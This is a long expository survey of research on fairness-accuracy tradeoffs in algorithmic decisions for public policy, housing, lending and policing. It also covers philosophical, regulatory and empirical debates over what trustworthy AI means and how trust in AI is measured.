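Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, found almost no loss of accuracy from increasing fairness in four settings where an organization could help only a limited number of people. A county in Kansas could offer mental-health support to 500 people at risk of going to jail. El Salvador's education ministry could support 10,000 pupils at risk of dropping out in the state of San Salvador. The other two settings were housing inspections in San Jose, California, and a crowdfunding site for American schools.

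They counted a system as fair if its true positive rate was equal across groups, meaning that people who needed help were equally likely to be selected whatever their group. Before correction, this rate was 50% higher for white people than for others in Kansas, and the disparity in El Salvador reached 250%. The researchers chose a separate threshold for each group using one period's data and tested them on data from a later period. The separate thresholds greatly reduced the disparities and changed the positive predictive value by no more than one percentage point in any of the four settings.

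Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that scarcity helps to explain the result. When there are few places, the threshold falls among people with high scores, and those just below it may need help almost as much as those just above it. Replacing someone who has a 52% chance of needing help with someone who has a 50% chance reduces the number of correct selections by 0.02 on average. In the hiring example, each replacement reduced it by 0.74. They expect a larger loss of accuracy where places are plentiful or where a model predicts much less well for one group. They have not tested this explanation directly, and in Kansas the loss stayed negligible for every number of places they tried.

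The choice of measure also matters. An agency can select more people from a group with more need under equal true positive rates, but not under equal selection rates. The four settings therefore do not show that every kind of fairness can be achieved with little loss of accuracy.

Narla found that the same correction, applied to the same dataset, can reduce accuracy by very different amounts depending on the model. Three models predicted which law students would pass the bar exam. Setting separate thresholds for each racial group reduced the gap in selection rates by 96–97% in all three, but accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points for one model, 14.8 for another and only 1.0 for the third. The larger figures probably overstate how much accuracy was lost by making the models fairer, because the correction also gave mistakes about students who failed as much total weight as mistakes about students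 who passed, although far more students passed.

### When better information helps both

An institution may be able to avoid the tradeoff by learning more about the people or things it judges. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, studied this in American property tax, where counties estimate what each home would sell for and tax the owner in proportion. The tax is regressive if owners of cheaper homes pay a larger share of their home's value. Smith and colleagues define fairness as low regressivity, so their results don't cover equal selection rates or error rates.

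Poor information can make a property tax regressive without anyone intending it. Suppose one house is worth $100,000 and another $300,000, but an assessor who knows little about them values both at $200,000. A 1% tax costs each owner $2,000, which is 2% of the cheaper home's value and 0.67% of the other's. If the assessor finds out how big the houses are and revises the values to $150,000 and $250,000, the owners pay 1.5% and 0.83% of what their homes are worth. The correction makes the assessments both more accurate and fairer.

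The researchers used 26 million sales from 95% of US counties. One test compared a model that used three characteristics of each home with one that used every characteristic available. Accuracy and fairness changed significantly in 908 of 2,059 counties, and both improved in 907 of those. The claim that gains coincide more than 99% of the time is based on this result. A second test added census data about neighbourhoods to counties' existing assessments. Of the 1,619 counties in this test, 229 improved in both accuracy and fairness, nine had a tradeoff, and most had no significant change.

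These results do not contradict the theory, because the counties were not using the best available model. By this definition, perfectly accurate assessments would also be perfectly fair, but perfectly accurate hiring would still produce unequal selection rates whenever base rates differed. Smith and colleagues also explain how greater accuracy can make property tax more regressive. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed their assessments four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. Appeals mostly correct assessments that are too high, so they mainly lower the bills of these owners of expensive homes.

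The study uses sale prices as the true values of homes, although racial bias can lower prices in mostly Black neighbourhoods. The researchers argue that matching assessments to sale prices would still help owners there, because their assessments are currently too high even compared with those low prices.

Limited data can also affect groups unequally. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, consider a lender that must use one model for everyone. The model will fall short of the frontier if the lender has too few repayment records, which can raise one group's error while lowering the other's. They recommend collecting similar numbers of records from each group if the groups differ greatly. Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, proves that no learning method can guarantee equal performance across groups from limited data, even if the records contain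 no mistakes and a perfect rule exists. One reason is that small groups supply few examples.

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared two existing approaches using crime records from Baltimore. Hot-spots policing sends officers to places where recorded crime has been densest. PredPol, a predictive system, also gives more weight to recent crimes. For 300 simulated days, each method assigned 40 or 400 officers to neighbourhoods and updated its predictions with the crimes the officers detected and, in some settings, those the public reported.

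PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. In five, it also had the smallest gap in police presence between Black and white neighbourhoods. Across all the results, accuracy was unrelated to racial fairness but was related to how evenly officers were spread over individual neighbourhoods. The simulation's rules may partly explain this link. One officer has a 50% chance of detecting a crime in the neighbourhood, but a second raises it only to 75%, so concentrating officers detects fewer crimes per officer.

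PredPol's bias also grew faster by most measures, and Semsar and colleagues warn that its advantage might not last beyond 300 days. The direction of the bias depended on the data. PredPol's targeting shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when it used data on aggravated assaults alone and, in most settings, towards white neighbourhoods when it used data on all crimes. The simulation assumes that every crime was recorded and that police presence deters no one, so it is weak evidence about what would happen in practice.

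### Equally accurate models

Developers can sometimes reduce a disparity without collecting new data or losing accuracy. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes model multiplicity, in which several models predict about equally well overall but differ in other ways, such as their effects on different groups. Suppose the employer in the worked example tries a second model that sorts the applicants differently.

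| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Selected from group A | 50, of whom 40 qualified | 46, of whom 38 qualified |
| Selected from group B | 32, of whom 16 qualified | 36, of whom 18 qualified |
| Correct decisions | 160 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Gap in selection rates | 18 points | 10 points |

Both models select 82 people, 56 of them qualified. The employer can therefore narrow the gap by eight points without losing accuracy. Some applicants still lose out, because two fewer qualified people from group A get jobs and two more from group B do.

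*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) found that for many datasets and types of model, retrained models varied much more in their selection-rate gaps than in their accuracy. Simply retraining a model and choosing among the results could therefore reduce a disparity. The experiments used small training samples, which make models vary more. According to the paper, companies with more data may get different results.

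American employers have a practical reason to look for less discriminatory models, because a court may ask whether such an alternative was available. Outsiders find it harder to look for these models. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) notes that the straightforward methods require the trained model or a large part of its training data.

Multiplicity also means a person's result can depend on an arbitrary choice between equally good models. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) concludes that this problem may be much milder than the worst case, because many competing models can make largely the same predictions. But if models agree about nearly everyone, switching between them can do little to narrow a gap between groups.

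### Making one group worse off

A developer can also achieve equality by harming one group without helping the other. Suppose the best possible cancer test misdiagnoses 5% of patients in one group and 20% in another group of the same size. A hospital that insists on equal error rates cannot get below 20% in the second group, so it must raise the first group's rate to 20%. The average rises from 12.5% to 20%, and no patient benefits. Than proves that, in general, if two groups have equal error rates, the overall rate cannot be lower than the best achievable rate for the group whose outcomes are harder to predict.

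Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down, a term from philosophers' objections to strict egalitarianism. They argue that it is common because researchers define fairness as a small gap between groups and then preserve as much accuracy as they can. That definition does not distinguish helping the worse-off group from harming the better-off one.

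They object that levelling down harms people needlessly, especially in medicine, where an accurate diagnosis is valuable in itself. They add that it shows a lack of equal concern for the people affected, can stigmatize the disadvantaged group and wastes a chance to improve that group's position. Most theories of distributive justice also do not support it, since under those theories it matters how well off people are as well as how large the gaps between them are.

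Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates instead. A hospital could require its test to detect at least 90% of cancers in every group. If the test missed too many in one group, the hospital could lower the threshold for a positive result and accept more false alarms, or pay for better scans. It would have no reason to make the test worse for anyone else.

The objection does not apply when one group gains what another loses. When the employer equalized selection rates, nine places moved from group A to group B. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) similarly distinguishes avoidable levelling down from losses that a fixed budget makes necessary. Minimum rates are also less useful when resources are fixed. If 100 people need a place in a shelter with 20 beds, the shelter cannot promise places to 90% of them.

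*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) reports on a change Meta made to its advertising system to comply with a legal settlement. The change reduced the group differences measured under the settlement, but it also raised advertisers' costs, so people saw fewer advertisements for opportunities, an outcome the settlement's measures did not rule out.

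In one of Narla's tests, a model trained on data from the American loan company Lending Club flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as it flagged the richest quarter. The correction made the two rates almost equal, but it also raised the share of borrowers flagged from under 4% overall to about 40% at every income level. The true default rate was 20%. Here too, the correction changed the model's aim as well as its fairness, so making the rates equal may not have caused most of the increase.

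Supporters of group measures can accept the objection and change the measure. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) lists other principles a developer could use, such as making the worst-off group as well off as possible, giving extra weight to benefits for worse-off groups, or bringing people up to an adequate level. A developer could also keep equality but add a minimum for each group that rules out levelling down. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) warns that these principles can fail if developers turn them into rules about equality between groups. For example, if a rule requires the same share of each group to reach an adequate level, a developer can meet it by pushing people below that level.

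Someone could also defend levelling down as a way to force improvements. Suppose an airport's face-recognition gates often fail to recognize Black passengers. Closing the gates makes everyone queue, but it gives the airport a strong reason to buy gates that work for everyone. This defence is plausible when the harm is a short delay and a better system is available. It is much weaker for cancer screening, where patients could die in the meantime. Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that developers do not currently collect or report the evidence they would need to justify levelling down.

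### Privacy

An institution cannot compare groups without knowing or estimating who belongs to them. Smith and colleagues could not test directly whether better assessments would help Black homeowners, because they had no data on individual owners' race. They compared neighbourhoods instead, and found that adding census data lowered assessments on average where more than about 30% of residents were Black. But some of the owners who benefited may not have been Black. Tax assessors usually lack data on owners' race too. They could guess it from other data, but wrong guesses would distort the comparison, and some owners might object to the guessing.

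Publishing the results can also reveal private information. The COMPAS data that Narla used for testing included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. When a group has only one member, anyone who can identify that person can learn from the group's error rate whether the algorithm's prediction about them was wrong. An auditor could leave out very small groups, which also makes the statistics more reliable, but then nobody would check how the algorithm treats those people.

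Differential privacy is a formal way to protect individuals, usually by adding random noise so that including or removing one person's record barely changes the published result. The noise distorts statistics about small groups more than those about large ones. Suppose an algorithm wrongly flags 400 of 1,000 harmless people in one group and 8 of 20 in another, so both false positive rates are 40%. If noise changes each count of wrongly flagged people by up to three, the first rate stays between 39.7% and 40.3%, but the second could range from 25% to 55%.

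Than cites an earlier proof that a classifier cannot combine differential privacy, exactly equal treatment of groups and useful accuracy. The proof concerns exact equality, so it does not rule out a private and accurate classifier with a small gap between groups.

Outside auditors can sometimes avoid handling personal data by having the institution run their tests, as the journalists did in Amsterdam, but they then have to rely on the institution's calculations.

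### Reaching those in greatest need

Public agencies often rank people by need and help those at the top until the money runs out. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) shows that this can produce large differences between groups even if the agency treats people with equal need alike.

Suppose 100 people apply to a shelter, 50 from group E and 50 from group F. Of the 20 in greatest need, 18 are from group E and two are from group F. The shelter houses these 20 first, then fills any remaining places by lottery. If it has fewer than 20 places, it holds a lottery among the 20.

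| Places | Share of E housed | Share of F housed | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 68% | 52% | 16 points | 1.3 |
| 20 | 36% | 4% | 32 points | 9 |
| 10 | 18% | 2% | 16 points | 9 |

The difference between the two groups' selection rates is 16 percentage points whether there are 60 places or ten. But members of group E are 1.3 times as likely as members of group F to get a place when there are 60, and nine times as likely when there are ten. If nobody from group F got a place, the ratio would be infinite. Moon and Guha argue that such ratios matter because they can strengthen people's sense that the system is unequal.

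The agency could instead reserve places for each level of need, for example 12 of its 20 places for people in greatest need and eight for everyone else. On average, it would then house 28% of group E and 12% of group F, and the ratio between the two rates would fall from 9 to 2.3. But eight of the 20 people in greatest need would go without a place so that eight people in less need could have one.

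Someone who cares most about need will prefer the strict ranking. With 20 places, the agency can use it to house everyone in greatest need from both groups, so if only those people count as in need, the false negative rate is zero for both groups. This defence holds only if the agency has measured need correctly. If group F's members are less likely to have medical records that prove how ill they are, the ranking will leave out people who should have come first, as the hospital's cost-based model did.

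## What "trustworthiness" means

Relying on a person or thing to do something means acting on the supposition that it will. People rely on ticket sellers, microwave ovens and tides in this sense. Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, adds that they need not believe the supposition. For example, a caseworker at a shelter that houses people in order of need may have no time to check the ranking, and so rely on it while doubting that it is right.

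Trust is an attitude people have towards someone or something they rely on, and trustworthiness is what makes that person or thing deserve it. Each can exist without the other. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) gives the example of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualifications. Her patients probably trusted her, but she was not trustworthy. Prejudice can also make people distrust someone who deserves their trust. A city could therefore raise public trust in a welfare algorithm without improving the algorithm, or improve it without anyone trusting it more.

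### Trust as reliance on goodwill

In *Trust and Antitrust*, Baier (1986) argues that trust is reliance on another person's goodwill, which leaves the truster vulnerable if that goodwill runs out. She distinguishes this from merely relying on people. If someone has poisoned food in the local shops, customers may have no choice but to keep buying food there, and may count on new security guards to scare poisoners off. They then rely on other people's fear of getting caught, but no longer trust those people. Similarly, the philosopher Immanuel Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits as a clock. If Kant had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them.

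Richard Holton replied with the example of a confidence trickster who pretends to be collecting money for a sick child. The trickster relies on his victims' goodwill, including their goodwill towards him, but he does not trust them, so reliance on goodwill is not enough for trust. According to *Making Trust Safe for AI?* (Viehoff, 2023), Holton thinks the truster must also take a "participant stance", which involves treating the other person as someone who could betray them. The trickster would be annoyed if a victim kept her money, but he could hardly feel betrayed.

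Goodwill may not be necessary for trust either. A client can trust a lawyer who dislikes him to keep his secrets, because the lawyer has a duty to keep them. Some philosophers therefore base trust on the trusted person's commitments or obligations instead of their feelings. Most philosophers agree that trust requires more than reliance, but they have not settled what else it requires.

### The argument that nobody can trust AI

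Both Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, and Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, use these accounts to argue that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People can trust only someone who is able to act from the right motives, such as goodwill, or to bear an obligation.
2. AI systems have no such motives and cannot bear obligations.
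3. People can therefore rely on AI systems, but they cannot trust them.

Hatherley supports the first premise by comparing a burglar with a patient. The burglar has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday for a month and relies on her to do it again. The patient expects help from a doctor who has looked after him for 15 years. Both predict what someone else will do, but only the patient trusts that person.

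Ryan argues that trust requires more than a rational prediction of how someone will behave. Some philosophers think such a prediction is enough, and he accepts that AI would meet that standard. To show that it is too weak, he uses Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict his behaviour and rely on it, but they have no reason to trust him.

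To support the second premise, Ryan argues that a machine may imitate concern for someone, but nothing matters to it. Hatherley points out that if a system's wrong diagnosis led to a patient's death, people would blame its designers, the doctor or the hospital, but nobody would think the software had failed in its duty.

Hatherley and Ryan both think the dispute is about more than terminology. Hatherley fears that if software becomes better than doctors at diagnosis, patients will have to depend on something that cannot care about them. Ryan fears that companies will call machines trustworthy to avoid responsibility, as if a carmaker could blame a crash on the car's decisions. He would replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI".

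The second premise is hard to deny for a credit score. Some philosophers do credit AI with a minimal kind of agency. Durán and Pozzi describe how these philosophers compare AI to the Berlin key, which helps keep a building secure because its owner can't take it out of the lock until the door is locked. But nobody would hold the key responsible for a burglary, so this kind of agency is not what Ryan and Hatherley say AI lacks. Current AI agents, which pursue goals over long tasks, are a harder case, and Ryan limits his argument to systems built for specific tasks. But pursuing a goal is different from owing somebody something. The first premise is easier to challenge.

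### Trusting a car, a rope or a map

People say they trust Google Maps to find the fastest route, or don't trust their phone's battery to last through a run. In *Trustworthy AI*, a reply to their critics, Simion and Kelp argue that anyone who denies we can trust such things has to explain why ordinary speakers are so often mistaken. Ryan and Hatherley could answer that the speakers are using a metaphor, as when a lecturer complains that her laptop loves to crash while she teaches. But the lecturer would readily admit that her laptop doesn't love anything, while a climber who says she trusts her rope would be less likely to admit that she doesn't really trust it.

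C. Thi Nguyen argues that trusting something means relying on it without stopping to ask whether it will fail. By this definition, we can trust the rope and even the ground underfoot. The definition also implies that Kant's neighbours trusted him once they stopped wondering whether he would appear, whereas Baier says they did not.

Viehoff adds that if we cannot trust machines, we cannot distrust them either. The council of welfare recipients that opposed Amsterdam's fraud model thought that the model would make mistakes, but it also objected to the city scoring every applicant. On Ryan's account, the council could distrust the city but could only call the model unreliable, which leaves out part of its complaint. Ryan could reply that this is the right result, since the city chose to score people and was able to stop.

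Trust in machines may also be a distinct kind of trust with its own conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust notes that most philosophers would accept other kinds of trust only if they share important features with trust between people. Al (2023), in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, argues that trust in AI lacks the most important one. Trust can help people cope with being vulnerable because the trusted party responds to being trusted. A friend who knows you are counting on her has a new reason to turn up. Al thinks animals and institutions can respond in this way but narrow AI cannot. A credit model, for example, gives the same score whether or not the applicant trusts it.

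### Trust as reliance without checking

Mariarosaria Taddeo treats trust as a property of reliance instead of a separate relationship, and Ferrario develops her idea. On this account, the less effort a person spends monitoring something they rely on, the more they trust it. All reliance then involves some trust, and a person can trust a machine without attributing motives to it.

Ferrario imagines Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI system to look for signs of COVID-19 in X-rays. Bob relies on the system appropriately, following it when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. But he keeps rereading its documentation, interrupts colleagues for second opinions and has an engineer build him a special interface. His colleagues rely on the system just as appropriately with far less effort. Bob trusts it less than they do, although their decisions are equally good.

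Durán and Pozzi doubt that giving up monitoring turns reliance into trust, since people rely on many things they never check. Another problem is that people can stop checking for bad reasons. A caseworker with 200 files and one afternoon will accept most of an algorithm's recommendations, and by this measure trusts it a great deal. Ferrario can answer that how much someone trusts a system is a separate question from whether that trust is justified. Trust is justified when it comes from the system's actual capabilities, such as accuracy and safety, which are what make it trustworthy.

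This account suits researchers because they can measure how often people check a system, and experiments on reliance do so in various ways. It is less helpful to a loan applicant, or anyone else who is scored by a system and has no opportunity to check it.

### Trusting the people behind the system

Margit Sutrop argues that when people speak of trusting AI, they really trust or distrust those who develop and use it. Ryan agrees that this kind of trust is possible. A buyer on eBay relies on the website's software to process a bid, but trusts the company to protect her from fraud. Philip Nickel proposes a compromise in which a doctor can give an AI system authority over part of a decision and expect it to work as it should, but only its designers have a moral obligation to make sure that it does.

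Durán and Pozzi object that systems which learn from data may behave in ways their developers could not foresee. Ryan answers that companies are already responsible for making sure their products do not harm people, including products that learn. He thinks it would be good if this responsibility made companies more cautious about what they release.

For decisions about benefits, jobs and bail, this reply is the most useful, because an institution can explain itself, apologize and change its practice. But a trustworthy institution can still use an unreliable system. Amsterdam published its methods, consulted critics and stopped its pilot when the results were poor, but its model still flagged the wrong people. An applicant has reason to ask about both the city's conduct and the model's accuracy, since neither guarantees the other.

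### Relying on a system that nobody can follow

Reliance needs a justification, whatever else trust involves. Durán and Pozzi compare two ways of justifying reliance on a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow.

The more popular approach to trustworthiness is transparency, which usually means finding out how the model reached its result. In one example, a model classed a 23-year-old man from Vietnam as having a low income, although he had $14,000 in capital gains and only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 had low incomes. A tool that measures the influence of each input showed that the result came mainly from his marital status, relationship and education rather than his ethnicity or country of origin.

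A tool that explains a model's results may be wrong or biased, and a second tool used to check it may have the same problem. Even a correct explanation may not show that a result is right. For example, a doctor may learn that a model classed a mole as cancerous because it was large and asymmetrical, but still not know whether it is cancerous.

The alternative, computational reliabilism, does not require anyone to see inside the model. It holds that people may rely on a system that produces valid results more often than not. Evidence of this reliability comes from technical tests of the system, the scientific knowledge built into it, and other experts' scrutiny of its results. For example, when the company BenevolentAI's system suggested the drug baricitinib for COVID-19, other researchers warned that the drug could increase herpes infections in some patients, and the team became more cautious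 about recommending it for them.

Durán and Pozzi raise two objections to this approach. A system can count as reliable even if its rare mistakes are disastrous, such as telling a cancer patient that he is healthy. And when only a few kinds of evidence are available, they have too much influence on the verdict.

A system that is right "more often than not" can also be more reliable for one use than for another. The hiring algorithm in the worked example decides correctly for 80% of applicants in each group, but being selected is much weaker evidence that an applicant is qualified if they are from group B. Anyone who calls a system reliable has to specify which of its outputs they mean and what they are using it for.

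The two approaches also depend on each other. An auditor can test an explanation tool on simple models whose workings are already known. If the tool does well, the auditor has some reason to rely on it without a second tool to explain it, which stops the regress. An explanation can also reveal a fault that a test of overall accuracy missed, such as marking down people with a particular first name.

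### The official lists

Governments and standards bodies have listed the qualities they want AI systems to have and mostly ignored the dispute about motives. In 2019 the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists seven characteristics. ISO/IEC TS 5723, a vocabulary published in 2022, defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way" and gives 15 characteristics as examples.

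| Concern | EU expert group | NIST | ISO/IEC TS 5723 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working properly and safely | Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient | Accuracy, reliability, robustness, resilience, safety, security, quality, integrity, availability, authenticity, usability |
| Privacy | Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced | Privacy |
| Openness and responsibility | Transparency; accountability | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable | Transparency, accountability |
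| Human control | Human agency and oversight | No separate item | Controllability |
| Fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Not among the examples |
| Wider effects | Societal and environmental well-being | No separate item | Not among the examples |

The European list has had the most legal influence. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes how the EU's AI Act of 2024 turned it into duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and adequate accuracy. The paper interprets the Act as treating a system as trustworthy if it functions correctly, meaning it keeps meeting requirements set in advance. The American list is under political pressure. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework, which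 could affect how the framework deals with fairness.

A list of qualities tells developers what to work on, but it doesn't define trustworthiness, because it doesn't explain why the qualities belong together, how much of each a system needs, or whether strength in one makes up for weakness in another. Suppose an agency scores two systems out of ten, giving one 9 for accuracy and 3 for fairness, and the other 6 for both. The systems are equally trustworthy if the agency adds the scores, but only the second is trustworthy if it requires at least 5 for each quality. NIST leans towards the stricter approach, since it says trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristics. *Beyond the algorithm* (2026) proposes a way of combining the qualities that also uses thresholds.

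ISO/IEC defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet expectations in a verifiable way, but this depends on whose expectations count. A welfare office may expect a model to find more errors, while an applicant expects it not to treat her as a suspect because she is foreign. Expectations can also be too low. If people expect an algorithm to be unreliable and it verifiably is, it meets their expectations without deserving trust.

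The qualities can also conflict. The expert group gave the example of predictive policing, which might reduce crime but involves surveillance that restricts people's liberty and privacy. It advised developers to reason openly about such conflicts, and not to go ahead with a system in its current form if they could not find an ethically acceptable compromise. The advice is sensible, but two police forces could follow it and reach opposite decisions. Conflicts also arise within a single quality. "Fairness" on these lists could mean equal selection rates, equal error rates or predictive parity, and a system that improves on one may get worse on another.

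### A system that is reliably unfair

Fairness could relate to trustworthiness in three ways. It could be one component of trustworthiness, which an agency weighs against other components. It could be a requirement, so that no unfair system is trustworthy. Or the two could be independent, so that a system can be fully trustworthy and still unfair.

In the example where racism at a university lowers minority students' grades, the university uses a model to turn minority applicants away. The model predicts those grades accurately every year, keeps its data secure and documents every decision.

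If fairness is one component of trustworthiness, this system's unfairness makes it less trustworthy, but its other merits could outweigh that. This is odd, because better data security does nothing for the rejected applicants. If fairness is a condition of trustworthiness, the system fails. But someone must then choose the measure of fairness and decide how large a gap to allow, since almost every useful system violates some measure. If fairness is independent of trustworthiness, the system is trustworthy, but the university is treating people unjustly. This view separates unfairness from untrustworthiness, which need different repairs, but a public body could then advertise a discriminatory system as trustworthy.

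In Simion and Kelp's theory, a system's trustworthiness depends largely on its purpose. *Beyond the algorithm* explains that they define trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations, and derive a machine's obligations from what its designers intended it to do and what it has a history of doing successfully. The university's model meets its obligations if it exists to predict grades, and fails to meet them only if its purpose includes treating applicants fairly.

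Durán and Pozzi discuss a neural network whose makers said it could tell criminals from other people by their faces with about 95% accuracy. They call it reliable but say that no one could trust it, because a judge who jailed people for the curve of their noses would violate their rights. The example is good evidence that accuracy does not justify a decision, but weaker evidence about trustworthiness, because someone could trust the network's predictions and still think that no court should use them.

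Part of the disagreement goes away once people specify who is relying on the system and for what. An admissions officer looking for students who will get high grades can rely on the university's model, but an applicant who wants the university not to penalize her for its own racism can't. She never chose to rely on the model, yet its use harms her. If "trustworthy" is meant to reassure people like her, a system must be fair to count as trustworthy, and whoever uses the word should state which kind of fairness the system has.

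### Whether the term does more harm than good

Lewis, Marsh and Pitt call talk of trustworthy AI "marketing speak". They complain that companies describe their systems as trustworthy while claiming to have no control over them after the sale, which leaves harmed customers with nobody to blame. Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense ‘Trustworthy AI’*, shares the worry about misplaced responsibility but expects people to keep using the term. He would like researchers to pay more attention to distrust, because it can reveal unfair uses of power. The label could also work against a company, because others can test its promise of a trustworthy system, but only if the promise names the qualities and thresholds the system must meet.

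In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) argue that the EU equates trustworthiness with acceptable risk. After reviewing research on trust in institutions and on AI in the public sector, they concluded that the EU has a simplistic idea of trust and oversells what its law can do. Their 2022 working paper warns that people's trust in AI systems may not match how trustworthy the systems are.

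Low risk and trustworthiness don't always go together. A surgeon who offers a dangerous operation is trustworthy if she is honest about the odds. An agency whose algorithm wrongly flags only one applicant in a thousand may pose an acceptable risk, but it is not trustworthy if it hides those mistakes. Whether a risk is acceptable also depends on who decides. A regulator may accept a false positive rate that the people wrongly investigated would not.

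The criticism is stronger because the EU wants more people to use AI. The Regulatory Review's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?* (2023) explains that the EU hoped regulating risks would increase trust and so encourage people to use AI. *Beyond Trustworthy AI* points to the Act's first article, which lists promoting the uptake of trustworthy AI as one of its purposes. More trust is an improvement only where the systems deserve it. In the Act's defence, a legislature can require companies to test for risks and keep records that an inspector can check, even though it cannot order them to have goodwill. Those duties could protect people even if "trustworthy" is the wrong word for the systems that result.

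### Four worldviews

In *The epistemologies of trust*, Broniatowski, Joubin and colleagues (2026) doubt that a better definition would end these disputes. They call trust a "boundary object", a sociologists' term for something that different groups all use but interpret differently, and they trace the interpretations to four worldviews. The paper grew out of discussions among institute leaders at George Washington University.

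In the technocratic view, trust is a matter of measurement. In the relational view, it is a matter of agency and a social contract. The university's Elliott School reports that Joubin, the paper's second author, locates trust in the relationship between people and a system, not in the machine alone. The critical view contrasts trust with power, and the pragmatic view relies on what the paper calls "pedestrian verification".

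Someone with the technocratic view would ask about the error rates of Amsterdam's welfare model, while someone with the relational view would ask what the city and its residents owe each other. A critic would ask why the city was scoring people on welfare at all. A pragmatist might ask whether caseworkers could routinely check the model's recommendations.

The scheme helps explain why the argument about motives seems to have so little to do with the official lists. Ryan and Hatherley start from relationships between people, while the standards bodies start from what an auditor can test. But a discussion at one university cannot establish that there are exactly four worldviews or how many people hold each.

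Broniatowski and colleagues recommend taking a pluralistic approach and acknowledging the contradictions. This would have given Amsterdam's officials a more complete set of questions to ask, but no way to choose between the answers.

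## Measuring trust and trustworthiness

Suppose a welfare office gives its caseworkers an algorithm that recommends which applications to investigate. A researcher could measure how much the caseworkers trust it by asking them or by recording how often they follow its recommendations. To find out whether it deserves their trust, the researcher would have to check how often the recommendations are right. Stated trust, reliance and trustworthiness are therefore separate measurements, and any of them can rise while another falls. Each of the last three rows of this table describes a different change from the starting position.

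| What happens | Stated trust, out of 10 | Advice followed | Advice right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 6 | 70% | 80% |
| The office adds a friendlier interface, but the model's data go out of date | 8 | 70% | 65% |
| Caseloads double, and caseworkers resent having no time to check | 4 | 90% | 80% |
| Developers fix a fault, but press reports about it make caseworkers wary | 4 | 50% | 90% |

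People's answers about how much they rely on an AI system are only loosely connected to their behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much participants said they relied on a system and how often they followed its recommendations. Differences in what participants said accounted for about 18% of the variation in what they did. Participants tended to report relying on the system more if they used its explanations and less if they looked at the underlying evidence.

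### How researchers have measured trustworthiness

Researchers often confuse these measurements. For *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed articles from AIES and FAccT, two leading conferences on the ethics of AI. They found 241 articles published since 2018 that used the word "trustworthiness" and kept the 43 that discussed it substantively.

The review sorted the articles' ideas of trustworthiness into seven themes. Some articles treat transparency as its foundation. Others stress audits and compliance, technical reliability, accountability for harm to society, or ethical qualities such as fairness. Some study how people come to see machines as humanlike. The rest borrow an existing definition, such as NIST's or ISO's, or a model from organizational research based on ability, benevolence and integrity.

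The articles' measurements varied just as much. They included questionnaires, interviews, technical scores such as positive predictive value, and counts of how often people agreed with a system. Mehrotra and colleagues object that questionnaires and agreement rates measure people's reactions to a system, while technical scores measure what it can do. When caseloads doubled at the welfare office, caseworkers followed more of the algorithm's advice, so a researcher who measured trustworthiness by agreement would conclude that the algorithm had become more trustworthy, although it had not changed.

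Of the 43 articles, 34 included no explicit check of whether their measurements were valid or whether the system had the qualities in question. Transparency came up in 21 articles, but reliability and safety in only three each. A company has little reason to correct customers who trust its product too much, since that could reduce sales. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore doubt that researchers can depend on developers to signal honestly how trustworthy their systems are.

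They conclude that trustworthiness is a contested concept, shaped by whoever has the power to define it. The seven themes alone are weak evidence for this, because an article about audits and an article about explanations may be studying different parts of the same thing. Better evidence is that some articles require a system to be understandable, while others accept proven reliability even if nobody can see how the system works. These two standards would lead a hospital to opposite choices between an accurate but opaque model and a simpler, less accurate one.

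### Following good advice and overriding bad advice

Early research on advice from algorithms mostly tested whether people would take it. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster who did worse. They called this algorithm aversion. In 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite, algorithm appreciation. People in their experiments gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

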